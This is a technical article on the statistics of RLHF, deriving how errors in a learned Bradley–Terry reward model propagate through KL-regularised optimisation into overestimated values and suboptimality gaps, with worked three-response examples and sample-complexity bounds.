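# Sources of uncertainty in policies optimised against learned reward models

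## The learned reward, the penalty, and what it means for a value to be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. A second model learns from these judgements to give any response a numerical score, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The score is an estimate of what people want, based on a limited number of comparisons, so it contains errors. A high score at the end of training may mean that the responses are better or that the scoring model is wrong about them. To know how good the trained model is, a developer has to work out how much of the score comes from better responses and how much from scoring errors.

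The standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on roughly 10,000 examples of good answers, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. They then collect comparisons between answers, on 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, and use them to train a reward model that scores answers. Finally, they run reinforcement learning against the reward model, for which InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts. Current recipes have many more stages, and RLHF is now used alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF is still used for qualities that no program can verify, such as tone and helpfulness.

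### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries held with 21 language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator prefers the second answer. Such a comparison yields a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, with no measure of how much better the chosen one is.

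To get numbers out of choices, RLHF relies on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response a to a prompt x has a true reward r\*(x,a), and that the probability of an annotator preferring a₁ to a₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(a₁ preferred to a₂ | x) = σ( r\*(x,a₁) − r\*(x,a₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. Annotators therefore sometimes pick the worse response, most often when the rewards are close, and the size of the gap is inferred from how often they do so.

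Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ). The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so confident mistakes affect the fit most. The result is the learned reward r̂, and the reward error Δ = r̂ − r\* has a separate value for each prompt and response.

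The true reward is partly a modelling assumption. The formula above uses one r\* for all annotators, but real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring these differences can bias the estimate. They also point out that someone has to decide whether r\* should represent an average over annotators, the preferences of a subgroup, or something else. The error in a value is its distance from r\*, so it depends on that decision.

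### The penalty and the optimal policy

A language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, is a policy, written π. Training it to maximise r̂ alone would drive it towards whatever r̂ scores highest, including odd responses that no annotator ever compared. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, give the example of a model that fills its answers with bold type and emoji. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it stood after the first fine-tuning stage. For a reward r, the regularised value of a policy is

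J(π) = E[ r(x,a) ] − (1/η) · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) ],

where E averages over prompts and over the responses that π produces. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when π often produces what π₀ rarely does. A policy that always gives a response to which π₀ assigns 2% has a divergence of log 50, about 3.9. With η = 1 the response has to earn 3.9 points of extra reward to justify that, and with η = 10 only 0.39. A larger η thus means a weaker penalty and a policy that follows the reward more closely.

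Many papers write the weight of the penalty as a single symbol instead of 1/η. Lambert uses β, as do Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, while Liu and colleagues use τ. The conversion is β = τ = 1/η, so β = 0.1 corresponds to η = 10, and a large β corresponds to a small η. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling η, so it is hard to judge the strength of the penalty from η without knowing the range of the rewards.

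The policy that maximises J has an explicit formula:

π_r(a|x) = π₀(a|x) · exp( η r(x,a) ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes two steps, and Lambert gives it in β notation. Solving the formula for r gives r = (1/η)( log π_r − log π₀ + log Z ). Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt turns it into

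(1/η) log Z(x) − (1/η) KL( π ‖ π_r ).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π_r, so π_r is the unique optimum.

For any two responses, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy is their ratio under π₀ multiplied by exp( η (r(x,a₁) − r(x,a₂)) ). A one-point difference in reward multiplies the odds by 2.7 at η = 1 and by 148 at η = 5. The formula also underlies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not train a separate reward model. DPO treats η⁻¹ log( π/π₀ ) as the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, and fits the policy directly to the comparisons.

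### Why a constant for each prompt changes nothing

Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the differences in reward between responses unchanged. The Bradley–Terry probabilities therefore stay the same, and no number of comparisons can reveal the change. The optimal policy also stays the same, because every numerator in the formula and Z(x) grow by the same factor, exp(5η), which cancels. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* that the same holds when developers replace KL with certain other divergences.

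Chi and colleagues note that adding c(x) to the rewards raises the optimal value by the average of c(x) over prompts, so a statement such as "the trained model has value 7.2" means nothing until someone chooses a zero point. They set it by requiring the average reward under some fixed calibration policy to be zero. If that policy is π₀, the value measures improvement over the reference model, which is usually what people want to know. The same caution applies to Δ. For comparison data, Zhao and colleagues measure the distance between two reward functions by how much their difference varies across the responses to a prompt, which excludes any shift common to all the responses.

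### Three meanings of "the value is off"

J is the regularised value under the true reward, and Ĵ is the same quantity under the learned reward. The policy π\* maximises J, and π̂, the policy that RLHF aims to produce, maximises Ĵ.

An evaluator may use a reward model to score a policy that somebody chose without consulting that reward model, for instance the reference model or another company's model. The misjudgement of such a fixed policy is

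Ĵ(π) − J(π) = E_π[Δ],

the average reward error over the responses that π produces. The penalty is the same in both terms and drops out. Because the policy has no connection with Δ, positive and negative errors tend to offset each other. This is the error that matters when the reward model serves as a judge between existing models.

The overestimate concerns the optimised policy:

Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[Δ].

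The expression looks the same, but π̂ now depends on Δ. Training has raised the probability of responses that r̂ scores too highly, so the errors no longer offset each other and the result is usually positive. This overestimate is the amount to subtract from the score reported for a training run's own output. Since nobody observes r\*, researchers estimate the overestimate using a stand-in for r\*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces curves by Gao and colleagues that plot the score from the reward model used in training against the score from a held-out reference reward model, and treats the distance between the two as the degree of overoptimisation. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the reference reward model matches r\*.

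The suboptimality gap is

J(π\*) − J(π̂),

with both policies valued under the true reward. It is never negative, and by the rewriting of the objective above it equals 1/η times the average KL divergence of π̂ from π\*. It tells a developer how much value the errors in the reward have cost, and hence whether more comparisons would be worth buying. Theoretical guarantees, including those of Zhao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, mostly bound this quantity. It compares π̂ only with the best policy for the same η and the same π₀. Under a very strong penalty both policies stay next to the reference, and the gap is tiny even if the model has hardly improved.

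Either the overestimate or the gap can be large while the other is small. If r̂ exceeds r\* by 0.3 on every response, the overestimate is 0.3 but the gap is zero, since the policy is the right one and only its reported value is wrong. If r̂ scores one excellent response far too low, the trained policy almost never produces it, so the mistake barely affects the overestimate, but the gap may be large. The gap is at most the overestimate plus the amount by which r̂ undervalues π\*, an inequality that Zhao and colleagues take from earlier analyses. An evaluator who knows only the overestimate therefore cannot use this inequality to bound the gap.

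### Equal reward errors, unequal uncertainty

Two reward models with equal error can leave policies with very different uncertainty, because the regularised objective may amplify or damp the error. An error of 0.1 in the difference between two responses changes their odds by a factor of 1.1 at η = 1 and by a factor of 7.4 at η = 20. Wu and colleagues trace the performance of the optimal policy to two factors, the accuracy of the reward estimate and the sensitivity of the policy's probabilities to that estimate. When the sensitivity is close to zero, a reward error hardly changes the policy. Estimating how uncertain an optimised policy's value is therefore requires estimating both the reward error on the responses that matter and how strongly the objective passes that error on to the policy.

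*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. The reference policy gives the first two responses 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward combines acceptability, with a weight of 0.6, with a spurious feature, and it scores the third response highest. The reward looks sound on samples from the reference policy because the third response is rare and the better of the two common responses scores higher than the other. From the closed form, the third response becomes more likely than the best one once η times its lead in reward exceeds log(0.49/0.02), about 3.2. With a lead of 0.1, that happens at η = 32. At η = 5, the third response is about 7% as likely as the best one.

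Experiments with real models also show that a reward model's accuracy on comparisons is a poor guide to what training will produce. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models were similarly accurate on data like their training data but diverged on other data. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of the same 16 responses, they chose different responses more than half the time. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the most accurate reward model did not always raise the true reward most, and the best choice depended on the initial policy. The reward model whose scores varied most across the initial policies' responses produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and those gains did not carry over to the true reward. These results fit the two-factor account, although the disagreement among the 25 models could come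 entirely from reward errors on different responses, without any difference in sensitivity.

### One prompt, one response, and a reward the model can represent

Most analyses treat RLHF as a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which the learner sees a context, takes one action and receives one reward, with no later consequences. The prompt is the context and the entire response is the action. Lambert explains that this suits the standard set-up because prompts come from a dataset, the response does not determine the next prompt, and the reward model scores the response as a whole. The bandit model fits less well for long conversations, where each answer influences what the user asks next, and for agents that read the results of their own actions. In these cases a reward error at one step can change which prompts the model meets later, an effect the formulas above leave out. Zhao and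 colleagues mention others' extensions to multi-step problems and expect their own techniques to carry over, but leave this to future work.

Both Zhao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also assume realisability, meaning that the reward model can represent the true reward function. Under this assumption, the reward error comes from limited data and shrinks as annotators compare more of the relevant responses. Without it, part of the error remains however many comparisons they make. For example, a reward model that cannot represent the difference between a correct proof and a fluent wrong one will not learn it from another 100,000 labels. A confidence interval derived under realisability will then be too narrow, by an amount that may not be detectable from the data.

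## Calculating how a reward error becomes a value error

For the KL penalty, exact formulas relate the reward error to the error in a fixed policy's estimated value, the overestimate and the suboptimality gap. All three follow from the maximum regularised value, as a function of the reward, and its first two derivatives.

### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy usually gives A, a mediocre answer. B is the best answer, and C is a rare one with no merit. The reward model scores A and B correctly but overrates C by 0.5, so it puts C level with B. With η = 4, the closed form gives these optimal policies:

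| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy π₀ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| True reward r\* | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Learned reward r̂ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Optimal policy for the true reward, π\* | 0.366 | 0.607 | 0.027 |
| Optimal policy for the learned reward, π̂ | 0.311 | 0.517 | 0.172 |

With a correct reward model, training would cut C from 10% of responses to 3%. With the faulty one, it raises C to 17%.

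### How the best attainable value depends on the reward

The formulas here are for a single prompt. With many prompts, each quantity is an average over them.

For a reward r, the highest regularised value that any policy can reach is

F(r) = (1/η) · log E_π₀[ exp(η r) ].

F(r) is the term (1/η) log Z from the rewritten objective, where Z is the average of exp(η r) over the reference policy's responses. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a standard lemma. In the example, Z is 3.65 for the true reward, so the best attainable value is F(r\*) = log(3.65)/4 = 0.324. For the learned reward, Z is 4.29 and F(r̂) = 0.364. A developer who trusts the reward model would report 0.364 as the value of π̂.

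The reward r_s = r\* + sΔ moves from the true reward to the learned one as s goes from 0 to 1. Let q_s be the optimal policy for r_s, so that q_0 = π\* and q_1 = π̂. E_s and Var_s are the mean and variance over responses drawn from q_s.

The first derivative of F along the path is

dF/ds = E_π₀[ Δ exp(η r_s) ] / E_π₀[ exp(η r_s) ] = E_s[Δ].

Multiplying the reference policy by exp(η r_s) and normalising gives q_s, the current optimal policy, so the slope is the average reward error over responses drawn from q_s.

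The second derivative depends on how the policy moves. Differentiating the closed form gives

dq_s(a)/ds = η · q_s(a) · ( Δ(a) − E_s[Δ] ).

A response therefore gains probability when its error is higher than average, and it gains faster when η is large or when it is already common. Multiplying by Δ(a) and adding over responses gives

d²F/ds² = η · Var_s(Δ).

This is the curvature. It is zero when the error is the same for every response, which agrees with the earlier observation that a constant shift in the reward leaves the policy unchanged.

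### The three value errors

The value error for a fixed policy π is E_π[Δ], as before. The learned reward overvalues the reference policy by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 but π\* by only 0.014, because π\* rarely produces C.

The overestimate of the optimised policy is the slope of F at the end of the path. It equals the slope at the start plus everything that the curvature has added:

E_π̂[Δ] = E_π\*[Δ] + η ∫₀¹ Var_s(Δ) ds ≈ E_π\*[Δ] + η · Var_π\*(Δ).

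The approximation uses the variance at the start of the path for the whole path, which is accurate when errors are small. In the example, the exact overestimate is 0.172 × 0.5 = 0.086, so the actual value of π̂ is 0.364 − 0.086 = 0.278.

For the suboptimality gap, subtract that actual value from the best attainable one. Since J(π̂) = F(r̂) − E_π̂[Δ], the gap is F(r\*) − F(r̂) + E_π̂[Δ], and integration by parts turns this into

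J(π\*) − J(π̂) = η ∫₀¹ s · Var_s(Δ) ds ≈ (η/2) · Var_π\*(Δ).

The 2 comes from the factor s, which averages one half over the path. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) contains the same integral as a formula for KL(π̂‖π\*), with η absorbed into the reward. The two versions agree because the gap equals KL(π̂‖π\*)/η, as the earlier rewriting of the objective shows. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that identity for any policy, including one that training has left short of its optimum. In the example the gap is 0.324 − 0.278 = 0.046.

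The reference policy incurs no penalty and has a value of 0.27, so training could add at most 0.054. Training on the faulty reward adds only 0.008, so the gap of 0.046 is 85% of the possible improvement. An evaluator who compares π̂ with π₀ using the same reward model would see values of 0.364 and 0.32, an apparent improvement of 0.044, which is more than five times the real one.

### Linear and quadratic parts

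The overestimate has a term linear in the error, E_π\*[Δ], and a quadratic term, η Var_π\*(Δ). The gap has no linear term. Halving a small reward error therefore cuts the gap to about a quarter but only halves the linear term of the overestimate.

The gap has no linear part because π\* is the best policy under the true reward. Near a maximum the value is flat, so a small change in policy barely reduces it. But if the reward model is wrong about responses that even the best policy gives, the reported value is wrong by that amount, although the policy may barely have changed.

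Under realisability, the reward error typically shrinks like 1/√n with n comparisons. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the policy's gap from optimal becomes about a hundred times smaller, while the linear part of the overestimate becomes only ten times smaller. The policy can therefore be nearly optimal long before its value is known precisely.

If the errors average to zero over repeated data collections, the linear part adds noise to the reported value but no bias. The quadratic part is always positive, so it biases the reported value upward. For small errors, this bias is about twice the gap, and collecting more data shrinks both at the same rate.

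### When the small-error formula fails

The approximation (η/2) Var_π\*(Δ) gives 0.013 for the example, less than a third of the true gap. The following table shows how accurate it is for errors of different sizes, signs and locations. In each row, one response has the wrong score and the other two have the correct score.

| Error in the learned reward | Overestimate | Exact gap | (η/2) Var_π\*(Δ) |
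|---|---|---|---|
| C overrated by 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| B overrated by 0.1 | 0.0697 | 0.0044 | 0.0048 |
| C overrated by 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.046 | 0.013 |
| C underrated by 0.5 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| B overrated by 0.5 | 0.460 | 0.064 | 0.119 |
| B underrated by 0.5 | −0.086 | 0.100 | 0.119 |

The formula is close for errors of 0.1, and its inaccuracy matters less than which response the error affects. The same error causes six times as much loss on B as on C. If the error affects a single response that π\* gives with probability p, the variance is p(1−p) times the squared error, and p(1−p) is 0.24 for B and 0.03 for C. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect when the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over K responses. Confusing the rewards of two responses then causes a loss of about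 ηΔ²/K, because a near-optimal policy rarely produces either of them.

For errors of 0.5 the formula fails because the policy has moved too far. When the reward model overrates C, C becomes more common along the path, and the variance of the error grows more than fivefold between π\* and π̂, but the formula uses only the variance at π\*. The next term in the expansion indicates when the formula is unreliable. For an error δ on a single response, that term is (2/3) · ηδ · (1−2p) times the quadratic one. The ratio is 1.26 when C is overrated by 0.5, so the correction is larger than the quadratic term itself, and 0.25 when C is overrated by 0.1. The ratio depends on η and δ only through their product, so if p is the same, an error of 0.1 at η = 20 throws the formula off by the same proportion as an error of 0.5 at η = 4.

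The formula understates the loss from overrating C and overstates the loss from overrating B because 1−2p is positive for C and negative for B. The optimal policy already gives B 61% of the time, so overrating B can't change the policy much. Even if the reward model gave B an enormous score, the policy could do no worse than always answer B, a loss of log(1/0.607)/4 = 0.125. The same limit for C is 0.90. Small errors therefore reduce value more on common responses, while very large overratings reduce it more on rare ones. An overrating of 1 causes a loss of 0.11 on B and 0.38 on C.

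The loss from underrating a response is also limited, because the policy can do no more than stop giving it. That loss is at most 0.007 for C and 0.23 for B. In the last row of the table, the reward model underestimates the trained policy's value by 0.086, so a check for overestimation would not detect the problem, even though the policy's true value of 0.224 is below the reference policy's 0.27.

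### Which responses the variance should come from

The formula requires the variance of the error under π\*, but nobody can sample from π\* without knowing the true reward. Analysts instead use policies they can sample from, each of which has a drawback.

The reference policy π₀ is the simplest distribution under which to take the variance of Δ. According to *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), the divergence between the two optimal policies is (η²/2) · Var_π₀(Δ) plus terms of order η³, so the variance under π₀ is good enough when η is small. It is already unreliable at η = 4, where overrating C by 0.1 gives an estimated gap of 0.0018 instead of 0.0007, because C is nearly four times as common under π₀ as under π\*.

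The formula with π₀ is exact at every η when the true reward and the error are jointly Gaussian over the reference policy's responses, because the variance of the error then stays the same along the whole path. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* shows that in this case the fraction of the attainable improvement lost to reward error is Var(Δ)/Var(r\*), or 1 − R². With a reward model that explains 90% of the variance in true reward, 10% of the improvement would be lost. This rule suits errors spread thinly over many responses, but it is unsafe when a reward model makes a big mistake about a few rare responses. With C overrated by 1, the rule predicts a loss of 3.4 times the attainable improvement, but the real loss is 7 times that improvement.

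The trained policy itself is the easiest to sample after training. Rewriting F(r\*) as an average over π̂ gives an exact formula for the gap that does not require π\*:

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[Δ] + (1/η) · log E_π̂[ exp(−ηΔ) ].

An evaluator who can measure Δ on the trained policy's responses can in principle compute the gap from those measurements. For C overrated by 0.5, the terms are 0.086 and −0.040, which add up to 0.046. This is difficult in practice because the exponential gives underrated responses a huge weight. If the reward model underrates B by 1, the trained policy gives B in only 2.8% of its responses, but each has a weight of 55, and together they make up 61% of the average. A sample of 100 responses would contain about three of them, and the estimate would depend on the exact number.

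The same difficulty limits a simpler bound. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) show that the gap is at most η · E_π̂[Δ²] if the learned reward is never below the true reward. In that case the policy moves towards the responses with the largest errors, so the trained policy's own responses have the highest mean squared error of any policy on the path. Underrating B by 1 violates this condition, and the gap is then 0.199, while η · E_π̂[Δ²] is 0.110.

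### From 1/ε² to η/ε

For several years the theory of RLHF made no use of this curvature. Zhao and colleagues, in their 2024 analysis, describe the older method with a paper by Xiong and colleagues as the example. It splits the gap into three parts:

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = −E_π\*[Δ] + E_π̂[Δ] + ( Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂) ).

The last part is never positive because π̂ maximises Ĵ. The older analyses therefore dropped it, which gives the inequality from the previous section. They bounded the other two parts by the average size of the error on the reference policy's responses, multiplied by a coverage coefficient that measures how much more often another policy may give a response than the reference policy does. With n samples, the average error is of order 1/√n, so a gap of ε requires of order 1/ε² samples, the same as for learning without a penalty.

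For small errors, leaving out the dropped part only doubles the bound, although the 2025 paper attributes the loss to it. The first two parts together equal η ∫₀¹ Var_s(Δ) ds, which is already quadratic in the error. The linear rate comes from the next step, which bounds the two averages separately and so ignores that they nearly cancel. When C is overrated by 0.1, their difference is 0.0013, about twice the gap, but their absolute values add up to 0.0068, ten times the gap.

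Zhao and colleagues keep the cancellation. They treat the gap as a function of the learned reward, differentiate it and apply the mean value theorem between r\* and r̂. Their Lemma 3.9 is the result:

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ η · E_π_f[Δ²],

where π_f is the optimal policy for some reward f = γ r̂ + (1−γ) r\* between the true and the learned one. The lemma also contains an equality, with the variance of Δ under π_f in place of the mean square, and there the printed version omits a factor γ that appears in the proof. The bound survives, since γ is at most 1. Anyone who used the printed equality for a numerical estimate would get about twice the right answer for small errors, because γ is then close to one half. Wu and colleagues keep the factor when they extend the bound to other penalties, each with its own constant, which is 1 for KL.

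The lemma is algebraic and holds for any learned reward. Deriving a sample size from it takes two more steps. First, π_f is unknown, so the error under π_f must be related to the error under a policy that produced data. Zhao and colleagues collect enough data to guarantee that η|Δ| is at most 1 for every response the reference policy can give. No response is then more than e⁴, about 55, times as likely under π_f as under the policy that supplies their second round of data. The guarantee requires on the order of η²D² samples, where D² measures how far the squared difference between two candidate rewards on a single response can exceed its average over the reference policy's responses. Second, under realisability the mean squared error falls like log N/n, where N is the covering number of the reward class, the smallest number of reward functions such that every function in the class is close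 to one of them everywhere. The gap is then of order η log N/n.

The total is of order max(η²D², η/ε) · log N samples. Ignoring constants and log N, reaching a gap of 0.01 at η = 4 takes about 10,000 samples under the older analysis and 400 under the new one, provided that η²D² is at most 400. For a gap of 0.001, the figures are a million and 4,000. Using comparisons instead of direct ratings multiplies the number by a further e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. This factor is 2.7 when B is 1 and 22,000 when B is 10. It arises because a comparison provides little information when one response almost always wins.

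Ji and colleagues note that Tiapkin and colleagues had already reached a rate of 1/ε in 2023 for a learner that only explores and does not have to perform well while learning. Zhao and colleagues were the first to prove this rate for contextual bandits.

### When curvature helps

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound, for direct ratings and for comparisons alike. For any ε below 1/256, any η above 4 and any learning method, there is a problem on which the method needs at least of order

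min( η log N / ε , log N / ε² )

samples to reach a gap of ε. The first expression is the smaller one when ε is below 1/η. In that regime curvature helps, and no method can improve on η/ε by more than constant factors and the factors for coverage and reward range. When ε is above 1/η the second expression is smaller, and the penalty no longer makes learning faster. At η = 4 the switch is at a gap of 0.25, so almost any gap worth aiming for is in the fast regime. At η = 400 it is at 0.0025, and a developer content with a gap of 0.01 needs as many samples as if there were no penalty.

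The proof uses a simple construction that makes the switch visible. There are M prompts with two responses each, and on every prompt one response is better by a small amount c. The reference policy gives both equally often. A learner needs of order 1/c² samples on a prompt to tell which response is better. If it cannot tell, it can do no better than keep giving both equally often, and the gap on that prompt is

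(1/η) · log cosh(ηc/2).

For small ηc, the value error is about ηc²/8, which is quadratic in the reward difference c that the learner failed to detect. For large ηc, it approaches c/2, which is linear in c. The error stays small only while the penalty is strong enough to keep the best policy close to an even split. Each prompt has its own better response, so there are 2^M possible reward functions, which is how log N enters the bound. In the proof, the switch between the two cases comes at ε = 1/(64η), a constant factor below the point where the two expressions cross.

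In later work, Ji, Zhao and colleagues find the same two regimes, with nearly matching upper and lower bounds. They add up the gaps over T rounds of learning with K possible responses. Ignoring logarithms, the total grows like ηK when η is below √(T/K) and like √(KT) when it is above. They also simulated a million rounds with four responses, both without a penalty and with η between 5 and 500. Without a penalty, the worst-case total kept growing like the square root of the number of rounds. With a penalty, growth slowed over time, and it slowed more at small η. The same learner can therefore begin in the slow regime and end in the fast one.

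*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar change for data collected in advance. With S prompts, A responses and a coefficient C for how much more often π\* gives a response than π₀, the gap is of order ηSAC/n up to η ≈ √(n/(SAC)), and √(SAC/n) for larger η. Both 2026 papers assume that the learner observes a noisy reward for each response and keeps a separate estimate for each one. Language models have far too many possible responses for these formulas to predict how many labels a developer needs. The formulas do show that which regime applies depends on both η and the amount of data, so the same η can be too large for a small dataset and safe for a big one.

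### The fast rate applies to the regularised value

The η/ε rate applies to the regularised value, which includes the penalty, but not to the true reward alone. When the reward model overrates C by 0.1, the average true reward of the optimised policy falls from 0.377 to 0.372, a loss of 0.0050. The regularised value falls by only 0.0007, because the faulty policy is closer to the reference policy and its penalty is 0.0043 smaller. To first order, the loss in true reward is −η · Cov_π\*(r\*, Δ), which is linear in the error and positive when the reward model tends to overrate the worse responses.

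The saving is real if staying close to the reference model has value in itself, for instance because it preserves abilities that the reward does not measure. The regularised value is then the right quantity to use. If the developer uses the penalty only to keep training stable, users experience the loss in true reward, which the fast rate does not describe. Ji, Zhao and colleagues point out that analyses that measure performance by the reward alone still need on the order of 1/ε² samples, even when the algorithm uses a KL penalty. They also note that a method with the best possible regularised total may not have the best total in plain reward.

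The fast rate also depends on realisability. Without realisability, the gap stops shrinking, and for a small remaining error it settles near (η/2) · Var_π\*(Δ). If the reward model in the example could never learn that C is worthless, the gap would stay at 0.046. Only a smaller η could reduce it, but that would also lower the best attainable value.

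## Estimating the reward error on the responses the policy produces

The formulas for the overestimate and the gap require the reward error Δ on the responses the optimised policy produces. Developers usually have instead the share of held-out comparisons on which the reward model agrees with the annotator. Liu and colleagues warn that high agreement does not guarantee good results after training. Optimisation steers the policy towards responses that the reward model scores too highly, many of which are rare or absent in the comparison data.

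### Why accuracy on pairs is a poor measure of the error

Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher. In the three-response example, overrating C by 0.1 leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so the faulty reward model is as accurate as a perfect one. Doubling every score also leaves accuracy unchanged, but it changes the policy as much as doubling η does.

Overrating C by 0.5 changes the order of the responses but has little effect on accuracy. Suppose annotators compare pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy, and choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Even the true reward agrees with only 57% of their choices, because the rewards are close and annotators often pick the worse response. The faulty model agrees with 54%, if its tie between B and C is broken at random. Two thirds of the pairs compare A with B, and the model scores both of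 those correctly. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about three points, nearly as large as the difference. Yet training on this model loses 85% of the attainable improvement.

The log loss is more informative than accuracy because it depends on the size of the score differences. But it is still an average over the comparison data, so errors on responses that are rare in the data hardly change it.

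### What maximum likelihood guarantees

Under realisability, theory limits the total error on the compared pairs. Let N be the number of candidate reward functions, or the covering number if there are infinitely many. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood reward satisfies

Σᵢ [ Δ(xᵢ, aᵢ¹) − Δ(xᵢ, aᵢ²) ]² ≤ c · e^B · log(N/δ),

where the sum runs over the n comparisons, B is the largest possible reward and c is a constant. The proof has two steps. First, the probability that a wrong reward function fits the data better than the true one falls exponentially with the total distance between the choice probabilities that the two functions imply. With N candidates, the winner's total distance is therefore at most log(N/δ). Second, the proof converts distances between probabilities into distances between rewards. This costs a factor of up to e^B, because a large change in reward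 barely moves a choice probability that is already close to 0 or 1. The sample sizes that Zhao and colleagues derive for comparisons contain the same two factors.

The right-hand side does not grow with n, so the bound on the average squared error falls as 1/n. For small errors and responses with similar rewards, c · e^B is about 32. With a million candidate functions and δ = 5%, the total squared error is then at most about 540, which gives a root-mean-square error per pair of at most 0.23 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.023 with a million. But the inequality limits only the total, so with 10,000 comparisons the error could be 1 on 540 pairs and zero on the rest, and the optimised policy may favour the responses in those 540 pairs.

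### Coverage coefficients

To get from the average error to the error on a particular response, Zhao and colleagues assume a limit on how unevenly the error can be distributed. For comparisons, their coverage coefficient D² is the smallest number such that, for any two reward functions r and r′ in the class and any response a that the policy can give,

[ r′(x,a) − r(x,a) − b(x) ]² ≤ D² · E_x Var_π₀[ r′ − r ].

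The term b(x) removes any shift common to all responses to a prompt, since such a shift doesn't affect comparisons between them. If the variance of the error over the reference policy's responses is 0.01 and D² is 100, the error on a single response can be as large as 1.

When the reward of each response can vary independently and b(x) is the average difference under π₀, the coefficient for a response with probability p is (1 − p)/p, which in the example is 0.7 for A, 2.3 for B and 9 for C. If all 10,000 comparisons were about this one prompt, the guarantee above would only limit the error on C, relative to the prompt's average error, to about 0.5. If the reference policy produced C 0.1% of the time, the limit would be above 5, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 0.5.

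Older analyses use coefficients based on policies. Global coverage is the largest ratio π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) that any policy can reach. In the example it is 10, for a policy that always answers C. Local coverage considers only policies whose KL divergence from π₀ is within a limit. Zhao and colleagues use a limit of 2ηB, which is 4 in the example. Even a policy that always answers C has a divergence of only 2.3, so the limit excludes no policies. For long texts these ratios can be enormous, because any single text is very improbable under π₀, but D² can stay moderate if the reward model scores new texts by features they share with texts in the data. Neither type of condition implies the other. The choice affects the sample size, because the local coverage coefficient multiplies the leading term η/ε, while D² appears only in a separate term, η²D².

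### The linear case

Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. If the features are fixed and only the weights come from the comparisons, the reward error has an explicit standard error. Let vᵢ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison i, and gᵢ the difference between their rewards. The information in the data is the matrix

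M = Σᵢ σ(gᵢ)(1 − σ(gᵢ)) · vᵢvᵢᵀ,

and for large n the standard error of the reward difference between two responses whose features differ by v is

s(v) = √( vᵀ M⁻¹ v ).

The length of v, measured by the inverse data covariance, is greater in directions in which the compared responses seldom differed. A comparison between equally good responses has a weight of 0.25 in that covariance, while one with a reward gap of 5 has a weight of 0.007.

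Suppose there are two features, correctness and polish, and 1,000 comparisons between responses with similar rewards. In 960 of them, one response is better by one unit on both features, since careful writers tend to do well on both. In the other 40, one response is one unit more correct and one unit less polished. The diagonal entries of M are then 250 and the off-diagonal entries are 230.

| Difference from a typical answer (correctness, polish) | Ordinary length | Standard error of the reward difference |
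|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 1.41 | 0.065 |
| (0, +1) | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| (−1, +1) | 1.41 | 0.32 |
| (−1, +3) | 3.16 | 0.64 |

The answers in the first and third rows are equally far from the typical one, but the standard error for the polished wrong answer is five times as large. A held-out test would not reveal this, because 96% of its pairs would differ in the way shown in the first row.

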